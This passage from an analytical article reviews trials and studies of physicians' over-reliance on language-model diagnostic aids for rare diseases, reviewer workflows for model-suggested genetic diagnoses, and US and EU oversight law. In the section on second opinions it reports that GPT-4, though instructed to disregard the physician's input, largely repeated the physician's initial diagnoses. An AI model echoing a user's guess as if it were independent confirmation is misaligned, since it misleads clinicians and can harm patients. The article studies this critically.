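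The marking was also fairly generous, since an answer that was only "closely related" to the reference diagnosis counted as correct. The paper describes the main outcome in one place as a correct final diagnosis and in another as a list that includes the correct diagnosis. A physician who copied several of RaDaR's suggestions would score better under the second definition.

Six physicians dropped out of the RaDaR group and two out of the control group, and the analysis excluded all eight. If the six had got every case wrong and the two had got every case right, accuracy would have been 42.4% with RaDaR and 31.4% without it. The RaDaR group would still have been ahead under this extreme assumption, but by only 11 percentage points. The trial can't show whether RaDaR helps more than a general chatbot would, because the control group was not allowed to use one.

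Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found gains of a similar size. They asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 written cases, each of a different rare disease, first alone and then again the same day after reading a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the 27 mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among the 15 senior ones. No control group reread the cases without the model, so rereading could account for part of the gain.

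The model in that study diagnosed 90% of the cases correctly on its own. Even the senior physicians scored lower than that after reading its answers, so they must have rejected some correct suggestions. Physicians can lose accuracy by trusting a model too little as well as too much.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Chen and colleagues report the rise in calibration error as a warning sign, but their measure is hard to interpret. It is the average gap between a physician's confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the diagnosis's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A physician who is right in 28% of cases and always states 28% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet has an error of 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. For a physician who is right 49.44% of the time and says so, the error is 0.50. The measured values were 0.39 and 0.48, so the improvement in accuracy could by itself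 explain nearly all of the rise.

The confidence ratings for wrong answers are stronger evidence of a problem. The published percentages correspond to 39 of 144 wrong answers in the internet group and 60 of 91 in the RaDaR group. Per 100 cases, the results were:

| Answer | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.0 | 49.4 |
| Wrong, with low or moderate confidence | 52.5 | 17.2 |
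| Wrong, with high confidence | 19.5 | 33.3 |

The physicians with RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall than the internet group, but they were confidently wrong more often. They gave about 35 fewer unsure wrong answers per 100 cases. Three-fifths of that difference was matched by additional right answers and two-fifths by additional confident wrong answers.

Unsure and confident errors can have different consequences. If Lena's neurologist suspects the wrong disease but isn't sure, he will probably still refer her to a geneticist. If he is confident, he may order tests for that disease and stop looking for others. Physicians in both groups were also highly confident when they were right, so in the RaDaR group confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. The analysis was exploratory, though, and each physician gave five answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

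### When the suggestions are deliberately wrong

RaDaR's published trial results do not separate out the cases in which its list was wrong. Other researchers have studied such cases by planting errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial designed to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and did not focus on rare diseases. Its results appear in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

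The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

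Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participating physicians named the right disease as their first choice in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

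These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other participants were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

A system that is wrong half the time is close to realistic for rare diseases. RaDaR's five suggestions missed the reference diagnosis in 57% of the RareArena cases that stopped before any decisive test. The planted errors may have been easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares bad advice with good advice and can't show whether physicians do worse with a model that is wrong half the time than they do alone.

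### When clinician and system judge separately

Giving physicians a good model does not guarantee better diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources such as search engines. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 physicians was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

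Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 meant to work more like a colleague. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested it on general cases with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. In one arrangement, the physician wrote down diagnoses and next steps, then pasted them into the system with the case. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently, then produce a table showing where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with evidence for and against each diagnosis. In the other arrangement, GPT-4 gave its analysis first.

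Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the system gave a second opinion after they had answered, and 85% when it gave the first opinion. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before seeing the system's analysis, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case again.

The researchers also tracked how the second opinion changed physicians' scores, out of four, for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most for care. Scores rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Nearly all the physicians (96–97%) agreed that seeing the system's recommendations had increased their confidence, even though some of their answers had become worse.

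The second opinion was also less independent than the design intended, even though the researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them first, but only 3% of the time when it had not.

This kind of false agreement could be especially misleading for a rare disease. If Lena's neurologist entered a mitochondrial disease as his first guess and the model returned it, he might take the answer as confirmation when the model had only repeated his guess. A hospital could prevent this by running the model on the patient's record alone and storing its answer before the physician's opinion enters the system.

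All of these trials used written cases in which someone had already collected the findings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence comes from such cases. It instead tested suggestions that appeared during a simulated consultation, while physicians were still asking questions, and also found a sign of over-reliance. A wrong suggestion at that stage could do further harm by changing which questions the physician asks.

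### Whether errors are harder to detect in rare diseases

Aranzazu Viñas, the psychologist who suggested to Spichak that AI errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases, has some experimental support for this idea. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to imagine treating an invented rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still in development. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of 60 patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

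In the first experiment, which 105 doctors completed, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Doctors still gave the drug less often to patients labelled "lowly sensitive". Viñas told DHInsights that the doctors judged the drug highly effective for one group and moderately effective for the other. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on any patient, and the doctors did not notice that either.

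Acting on a wrong label can make it look right. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 10 of the 30 others. In the first group, 14 patients recover with the drug and 2 without it, for a total of 16. In the second, 7 recover with it and 4 without it, for a total of 11. The doctor sees more recoveries in the first group and may credit the label, although the difference arises only because the doctor treated more patients in that group. Something similar could happen in diagnosis if a doctor tests only for the diseases on a model's list, because an unlisted disease could not then be confirmed.

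Sixty patients with immediate, unambiguous results give a doctor far more feedback than any real rare disease does. If doctors miss a faulty system under those conditions, they are unlikely to notice one from a single patient whose test results arrive months later. But the experiments had no common disease for comparison, so they don't show that rarity itself makes errors harder to detect. The doctors also had only the labels and outcomes to guide their choice of treatment, whereas in diagnosis they can check a suggestion against the patient's record, and one decisive test can refute it.

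*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that automation bias grows as outputs become harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. Both findings indirectly support Viñas's argument, since most doctors are not specialists in a given rare disease and have few ways to check a suggestion quickly.

Experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by a model's wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists see thousands of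 mammograms, whereas even a senior neurologist may never have seen the disease that a model suggests for Lena. A doctor could also easily come to trust a system on familiar diseases, where it is usually right, and then extend that trust to an unfamiliar one.

Viñas's argument is therefore plausible but untested. It seems strongest when physicians have to notice that a system is unreliable, because that requires seeing many outcomes, and weaker when they have to reject a single suggestion and a good test exists. To test the argument, researchers could give the same physicians equally plausible wrong suggestions about common and rare diseases and compare how often they accept each kind.

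### Remedies for over-reliance

Having physicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's is a possible safeguard, but it doesn't appear to offer much protection at the moment of decision. Both groups in RaDaR's trial did this, and physicians with RaDaR still gave many confident wrong answers. Everett and colleagues compared having the physician go first with having the system go first and found no clear difference in overall scores (3.0 points in favour of the system going first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the system went first.

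The record is still worth keeping, because a hospital can compare it with the final answer to count how often the system led a physician towards or away from the right diagnosis. Chen and colleagues must already have this information. The RaDaR group made 24 correct diagnoses from memory in 180 cases, and it would be useful to know how many of those they abandoned after seeing RaDaR's list.

The evidence for displaying disagreement is harder to interpret because Everett and colleagues tested their comparison table together with a new prompt and an invitation to discuss the case, and no group used the system without the table. They credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, which used the same cases and scoring, but fewer participants in the later trial were using generative AI for the first time (8%, compared with 32%). The table also failed to appear in 10%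 of second-opinion cases. Longer explanations are not a reliable substitute for displaying disagreement, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Confidence cues have the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six general vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each case, based on the average of scores from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations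 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to planted errors in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and participants. The interval comes close to zero, so the true benefit could be quite small. Because the researchers tested the accuracy figure and the coloured lights together, the trial can't show which helped.

The lights may work less well on errors that models make on their own, particularly in rare diseases. The researchers inserted the errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three rating models were unlikely to share them. Models trained on little text about a disease may all mistake it for the same common lookalike and give that diagnosis a green light. They may also disagree so often that the warning is no longer useful. In *RareLens*, a typical pair of models had only one or two diseases in common on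 their lists of five. As with any confidence score, a hospital would have to check the lights against its own solved cases before using them.

The wording of an accuracy figure also matters. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples with help from a faulty AI system. They told one group that the system was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. People who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and were less likely to repeat the system's mistakes later, when they worked without it. A general warning about errors also helped, although in the last experiment people with both the warning and the AI still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

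Training alone is not enough to stop wrong recommendations from misleading physicians. Those in the first Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the recommendations were wrong. The follow-up required at least 10 hours, according to its registry entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, and the cues still improved scores. Neither trial included untrained physicians, so training may have reduced the harm, but it is unknown by how much.

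### How often the model can be wrong before physicians lose

Even physicians who accept too many wrong suggestions may be better off with a model if it is right often enough. Let *u* be a physician's accuracy without the model, *c* the accuracy when the model's suggestions include the right diagnosis, and *w* the accuracy when they do not. If *q* is the share of cases in which the suggestions are wrong, then:

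Accuracy with the model = (1 − *q*) × *c* + *q* × *w*

The physician breaks even when this equals *u*, which gives:

Break-even share of wrong suggestions = (*c* − *u*) / (*c* − *w*)

For rare diseases, *u* is 28%, the accuracy of the internet group in RaDaR's trial. The trial doesn't give *c* and *w* separately, so they have to be estimated. In earlier tests, RaDaR's list contained the right diagnosis for about 67% of Peking Union's records. If it did equally well on the trial's cases, and physicians were right 10% of the time when the list lacked the right diagnosis (*w*), they must have been right about 69% of the time when the list contained it (*c*) to reach 49.44% overall. The second row of the table assumes that physicians were always wrong when the list lacked the right diagnosis.

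The third row is for general diagnosis. Its value of *u* comes from Everett and colleagues, and the other two figures come from the first Pakistani trial, with the whole 28-point loss assigned to the flawed cases. The two trials had different physicians and cases, so this row is only a rough guide.

| Setting | *u* | *c* | *w* | Break-even share of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 28% | 69% | 10% | 69% |
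| Rare diseases, no recovery from a wrong list | 28% | 74% | 0% | 62% |
| General diagnosis | 75% | 85% | 57% | 36% |

On these assumptions, a model for rare diseases could be wrong in more than 60% of cases before physicians would do better with an internet search. The threshold is this high because physicians correctly diagnose few rare diseases without the model, so its errors can spoil few correct diagnoses. If RaDaR's recall was below 67% in the trial, the threshold would be higher, since physicians must have made better use of the lists that included the right diagnosis. In general diagnosis, physicians do well alone, so a model has to be right much more often to help them. This may also explain why people with a faulty AI did worse than people alone in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where the task was easy without help.

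The case for assistance is weaker when some patients have no rare disease, because every list of rare diseases is wrong for them. If RaDaR's recall is 67% and half of the patients have a rare disease, about two-thirds of its lists will be wrong, which is close to the break-even share. If only a quarter have one, 83% will be wrong. Physicians would probably reject a rare diagnosis more easily for a child with an ordinary viral illness than for a child like Lena, which would reduce the effect, but RaDaR's trial included no children with ordinary viral illnesses.

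The calculation also treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In RaDaR's trial, physicians with the system gave about 21 more right answers per 100 cases than physicians without it, but also about 14 more confident wrong ones. Suppose an unsure wrong answer does no harm because the physician refers the patient anyway. The system is then worth using if a confident wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. This is probably true when a cheap blood test can quickly rule out the suggested disease, but it may well not be in an emergency such as high blood ammonia in a newborn.

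## Who may turn a suggestion into a diagnosis

A confident wrong answer does less harm if people have to check it before anyone acts on it. In the reanalysis of 376 unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital, a language model's suggestions had to pass several checks before they could reach the families. Researchers from the hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research, Harvard University and OpenAI published the study in *NEJM AI* on 18 June 2026.

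OpenAI had a stake in the result. It made the model, o3 Deep Research, and helped support the study. The hospital is an OpenAI customer, and the OpenAI Foundation is funding the next stage. *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method and its limitations in some detail, but it is OpenAI's own account and so comes from an interested party.

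### From case packet to family

For each case, the researchers prepared a de-identified packet containing HPO terms, age, gender, any descriptive clinical diagnosis, sometimes clinicians' notes, and a filtered table of variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, predicted effect on the protein, ClinVar classification, and sequencing signal quality in the available family members. The researchers asked the model to give the most plausible molecular explanation and explain its reasoning.

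At least two team members then reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. They counted a diagnosis only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a CLIA-certified laboratory had confirmed it, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. CLIA is the set of US federal standards for laboratories that test patients' samples.

| Step | What it can stop | What can still get through |
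|---|---|---|
| De-identified packet | Disclosure of the patient's identity | An incomplete description, or a filter that removed the true cause |
| Model's explanation | Nothing by itself, though it gives reviewers reasons to check | A plausible account with an error in it |
| Two reviewers | Misread findings, bad references, poor clinical fit | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
| ACMG/AMP classification | Variants with too little evidence | A harmful variant that doesn't explain this patient's illness |
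| Consensus | One reviewer's enthusiasm | Agreement out of deference or fatigue |
| Certified laboratory | Sequencing errors | A real variant, wrongly interpreted |
| Return by the clinical team | A diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient they know | An error that only a specialist in the disease would notice |

A persuasive explanation is not enough for a diagnosis. The model highlighted a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* in a person with vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, and proposed a mechanism that could link the two. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told Spichak that she was "speechless". The idea still needs to be tested in the laboratory, and the team did not count it as a diagnosis.

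Even after a laboratory confirms a variant, specialists have to judge whether it explains the illness, as in Lena's case. The team diagnosed Kyra, a woman of nearly 28 whose muscles had been weak since she was nine, with a form of myofibrillar myopathy caused by a variant in *HSPB8*. OpenAI reports that damaging variants in *HSPB8* and another gene did not perfectly match the genes' best-known disorders.

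Reviewers also need to be able to do more than approve or reject the listed variants, because the correct diagnosis may not be among them. In one case of early psychosis, the model linked a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems. It suggested a 22q11.2 deletion (a missing piece of the chromosome), which was not in the variant table. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

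### How many diagnoses were new

The results varied widely between the four groups of patients. The intervals below come from Wilson's formula, which suits small counts.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.5–17.4% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 2.6–15.7% |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
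| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 3.7–37.9% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 3.0–7.4% |

Someone outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The seven provide a kind of blind test, since the model reached the same diagnoses independently. But better sharing of records would have revealed them without any reanalysis.

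OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a customer story from May 2026, gives a larger figure, crediting the technology with helping to diagnose more than 40 rare conditions. That count may include patients outside the study. The figure of 18 is safer because readers know how many cases it came from and what counted as a diagnosis.

The Boston yield of 4.8% is below the average for reanalysis, which is about 10% (interval 6 to 13%) in a meta-analysis of 29 studies cited in *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease*. Among the 176 patients who were not in the sudden-death group, the yield was 9.1%, close to that average. Specialists had already reviewed many of these cases several times, so reaching the average may be an achievement, though the study had no comparison group.

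In several of the Boston cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Software can search for such variants without a language model. In the European Solve-RD project, researchers searched the data of 4,411 undiagnosed patients for rare variants already known to cause disease and solved 120 cases (2.7%), as *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* reports. The patients were different, so the similarity to 2.9% may be a coincidence. Still, a hospital should probably run the simple search first and give the language model only the cases that remain unsolved.

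### Tests on solved cases and the confidence scores

The Boston team first tried the workflow on cases with known diagnoses. In a varied set, the workflow found the correct gene and variant in duplicate runs for 48 of 51 cases (94%). It returned the correct diagnosis in duplicate runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases (79%). In 15 cases with long-read genomes, which are sequenced in longer stretches of DNA, it identified the gene in all 15 but both disease-causing variants in only 12. The researchers used these tests to improve their prompts, so the results may overstate the final version's accuracy.

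The model also gave each answer a confidence score. On the solved cases, the mean minimum score was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was incorrect or unknown. The researchers used the scores to direct reviewers to the most promising candidates, but did not treat them as calibrated probabilities.

A high-scoring suggestion is much less likely to be correct in an unsolved case, because so few of the model's suggestions for those cases are correct. Suppose that 80% of correct suggestions and 10% of incorrect ones score above some threshold. In the two larger test sets, where the model was right in 93 of 108 cases, about 98% of high-scoring suggestions would be correct. In the unsolved cases, where only 4.8% of suggestions are correct, 29% would be. A reviewer who learned to trust high scores on solved cases would trust them far too much on unsolved ones.

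The reviewers saw the scores, so they might have judged high-scoring candidates too generously, although the ACMG/AMP criteria limit how generous a reviewer can be. They might also have dismissed low-scoring candidates too quickly, and no later step would catch that mistake. A hospital could use the scores to decide which cases to read first but hide them from at least one of the two reviewers.

### The reading behind each diagnosis

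ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes the study as a review of 18 patients' data, but omits the other 358 cases, which made up most of the reviewers' work. If each case produced one candidate and two people read it, the reviewers did 752 readings, or about 42 for every diagnosis and 68 for every new diagnosis.

The researchers did not measure clinicians' effort, time saved, cost or the work that false positives caused. ABC News gives their figure of about six to 10 minutes per case, but it is unclear whether this is how long the model runs or how long a specialist reads. The difference matters a great deal:

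| Minutes per reading | Total hours | Hours per diagnosis | Hours per new diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 7 | 11 |
| 30 | 376 | 21 | 34 |
| 60 | 752 | 42 | 68 |

Even 68 hours could be worthwhile when some families spend years searching for a diagnosis. But the table doesn't include consensus meetings, follow-up tests or second candidates.

*Evidence Aggregator* (Twede, Conard and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that finds papers about a gene and extracts the reported cases. The tool cut analysts' review time by 34%, but it was only about 80% accurate on details such as inheritance and phenotype, so a reviewer would still need to open any paper on which the diagnosis depends.

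Searching only for known pathogenic variants also reduces the number of cases experts have to review, although it can't find new ones. The 120 patients Solve-RD diagnosed were 21.2% of those with a candidate worth pursuing, which implies that experts examined about 566 cases, or fewer than five per diagnosis.

### Why two reviewers, and why they should work separately

The value of a second reviewer depends on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose 18 of 376 candidates are right, and each reviewer accepts 10% of the wrong candidates and rejects 10% of the right ones.

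| Rule for sending a candidate on | Right candidates sent on | Wrong candidates sent on |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 16 | 36 |
| Either of two may accept | 18 | 68 |
| Both must accept, mistakes independent | 15 | 4 |
| Both must accept, mistakes identical | 16 | 36 |

Requiring both reviewers to accept a candidate removes nearly all the wrong candidates, but also one or two right ones. The benefit disappears if the reviewers make the same mistakes, and they are likely to share some if they have read the same fluent explanation and seen the same confidence score. Each reviewer should therefore write down a verdict before they talk.

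### Settling disagreement and recording it

Consensus works only if a hospital has decided beforehand what happens when it fails. Here is one possible set of rules, which borrows the paired review from Boston:

| Decision | Who takes it | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Set a suggestion aside | Any reviewer or treating clinician, with a written reason | Another reviewer reads the case afresh |
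| Order a simple blood or urine test | Treating clinician, with the family's consent | The clinician's decision stands |
| Order an invasive or costly test | Treating clinician and a specialist | A case conference decides |
| Classify a variant | Two qualified reviewers | The variant stays uncertain |
| Accept that the variant explains the illness | Clinical geneticist and a clinician who has examined the patient | The diagnosis stays unconfirmed |

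Under these rules, any one person can set a suggestion aside, but confirming a diagnosis requires more than one. When reviewers can't agree on a classification, they should name the evidence that would settle it. In Lena's case, that was a test of both parents, which took far less effort than a long argument about an uncertain variant.

One overcautious reviewer could block a correct diagnosis for years, so a rejection should be provisional and visible to later reviewers. The reason for it may become outdated, for instance if the objection was that nobody had linked the gene to the disease and later research finds a link.

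Disagreement with the model can also mean that the record is wrong. Brownstein told Spichak about an early test on 20 solved cases in which the model seemed to get one wrong. When the team looked again, they found it had flagged a second diagnosis that the clinicians had missed. If they had marked the answer as an error, they would have missed that diagnosis again. The model also sometimes proposed two genes although the prompt asked for one cause, and in one patient variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped account for the muscle and developmental problems. Reviewers need a way to accept part of an explanation and keep looking.

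The record should include the packet, the model's version and prompt, its full answer, each reviewer's first verdict, the reasons for any change and any remaining dissent. OpenAI recommends versioned prompts, reference checks and audit logs for future studies. The first verdicts matter most for judging the reviewers, because a final consensus doesn't show how often one of them was persuaded to drop a correct opinion.

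### When the local clinician is not a specialist

The rules above assume that a specialist is available. In a small hospital without one, the paediatrician should be free to order a simple test or refer the child, but only a specialist centre should confirm a diagnosis. The hospital can send the centre the record with a specific question, so the family may not have to travel.

In Solve-RD, a panel of disease experts first evaluated the variants in bulk, and then the person who had submitted each case evaluated that patient's variants. This order uses scarce expertise where it saves the most time and leaves the final review to someone who knows the case better. A small hospital could use the same order, but if the local clinician objects that the diagnosis doesn't fit the patient, the case should go back to the panel instead of being closed.

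Another approach is to equip clinical geneticists to reanalyse genomic data themselves. In *Defining an approach to empower clinical geneticists to do genomic reanalysis*, Segal, McEntagart and colleagues (2026) studied how reanalysis could become part of routine follow-up, using software that combines a patient's variants with the clinical findings. A clinical geneticist who sees the patient again can add new symptoms, which a remote panel can't. The approach helps only where there is a clinical geneticist, and some of the researchers work for SimulConsult, whose software the study used.

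Emergencies need a separate rule. When a newborn has high blood ammonia, doctors must start lowering it before they know which enzyme is faulty. The doctor at the bedside therefore needs full authority to treat, but the specialists who receive the later test results can still be the ones who make the diagnosis.

### Deciding before a test or signing afterwards

By the time a specialist signs the final report, which many hospitals would describe as human oversight, someone has already chosen which diseases to test for, and the results fill the record the specialist reads. If Lena's neurologist had tested only for the five diseases on a list, the specialist could check those results but would see no sign of a sixth.

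In the Boston study, experts assessed the model's suggestions before anyone ordered additional tests. Such a review could greatly reduce a laboratory's workload. In the example above, the laboratory would receive 376 candidates if all of them went straight to it, but only about 19 if two independent reviewers had to accept each one first. Of those 19, 15 would be right.

Early control takes experts' time and can delay a test that would have resolved the question immediately. A specialist's review is hard to justify before a cheap, harmless urine test like the one for orotic acid, but much easier to justify before a muscle biopsy. A hospital could set the level of approval according to how much the test burdens the patient.

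The final signature still makes a named person responsible, and that person may notice a result filed under the wrong patient. But the signatory also needs to see which suggestions the team rejected and which tests it never ordered, because those choices are part of the decision.

### Tasks that software might do alone

"A human has to review everything that the AI does," Brownstein told ABC News. Such review is demanding but possible with 376 cases. If each of Solve-RD's 4,411 patients had one candidate and two readers, the review would take 8,822 readings, and every new discovery would be a reason to repeat them.

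*Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses* describes GEM, a program that scores how well a gene explains a patient's illness. The paper proposes that software periodically reanalyse every unsolved case, and that experts read only those whose score has risen enough to make a new diagnosis likely. According to the paper, limited reimbursement and low yields currently restrict reanalysis to cases where a physician asks for it. Without automatic reanalysis, most patients' cases would therefore not be reanalysed.

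This is the best argument for autonomy, but it lets the software reject cases without expert review. Suppose a threshold sends 75 of the 376 Boston cases to experts and retains 14 of the 18 diagnoses. The reviewers would do 150 readings, about 11 per diagnosis instead of 42, but would never see four patients they could have diagnosed. If they checked a random 50 of the 301 excluded cases, they would have only about a 50% chance of finding any of those four. The arrangement is defensible where nobody would otherwise have reviewed the cases, but harder to defend where it replaces a review that a hospital used to do.

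In several trials, physicians scored lower with a model's help than the model scored alone. Some people may see this as a reason to let the software decide, but those trials used written cases with known answers. In the Boston study, more than 95% of the cases ended without a diagnosis, and a model that confirmed its own suggestions would have given hundreds of families an unsupported diagnosis.

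Software could be allowed to confirm only the easiest cases, such as a well-documented pathogenic variant in a child with typical findings, but this would save little time because experts can check those cases fastest. Automation would be more useful for work that doesn't commit anyone to a test or a diagnosis, such as rerunning searches, alerting a laboratory when ClinVar changes a classification, and looking for a patient's diagnosis in other departments' records. Searching those records might have found some of the seven rediscoveries.

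### United States law

American law mostly addresses the software and leaves hospitals to decide how to divide authority. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules don't apply to it. The FDA published its interpretation of the law in 2022 and drew some criticism, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The current version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not binding.

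Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions in the law:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic or measuring device.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

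The treatment of genetic data is decisive for rare diseases. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA counts a file of genetic variants as a "pattern", even after someone has filtered it for variants associated with disease. Software that interprets such a file therefore fails the first condition, however well it explains itself. Applied to the systems in question, the guidance suggests the following:

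| Use | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Ranked list from symptoms and test results, for a physician with time to review its basis | Can be outside device regulation |
| The same list, with a variant file as input | Device |
| Suggestions for a newborn who needs treatment within hours | Device, because there is too little time for independent review |
| A list for parents to use themselves | Device |

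DeepRare could thus become a device when a physician uploads an exome. A commercial version of the Boston workflow would probably be a device too, because its packets contained variant tables. OpenAI states that the study does not describe or endorse any intended use of its products for diagnosis, which matters because the four conditions depend on the software's intended use.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended user and patients, the required inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results. The output should also identify missing or unexpected information about the patient. A program like DeepRare should therefore list the findings it dropped while converting a letter to HPO terms. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the advice. Many physicians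 lack that time and training when the program suggests a disease they have never seen.

The FDA ties this condition to automation bias, which it expects to be worse in urgent decisions. But a developer can meet the condition without anyone reviewing a recommendation. Even a careful review may fail, because the explanation shown may not reflect how the model reached its recommendation. Planted errors also misled trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial.

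### European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article requires two people to verify a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Boston's two reviewers therefore go beyond what Article 14 would require for a diagnostic system.

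AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software in Europe. Article 14 does not bind such software yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, these products remain subject to the EU's existing medical-device rules.

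Hospitals will also have duties under Article 26, which requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that gave this task to a paediatrician with ten minutes per patient and no specialist to call would struggle to meet that standard.

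## Harms particular to rare-disease patients and their families

If a paediatrician with ten minutes and no specialist to call accepts a model's wrong suggestion, the search for the real disease usually stops. The patient now has a diagnosis, so is no longer a candidate for referral and reanalysis. Doctors may put new symptoms down to the recorded disease, since nobody nearby knows what it normally looks like. With a common illness, a failed treatment often exposes the mistake, but most rare diseases lack this check. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of rare diseases have a treatment that changes their course.

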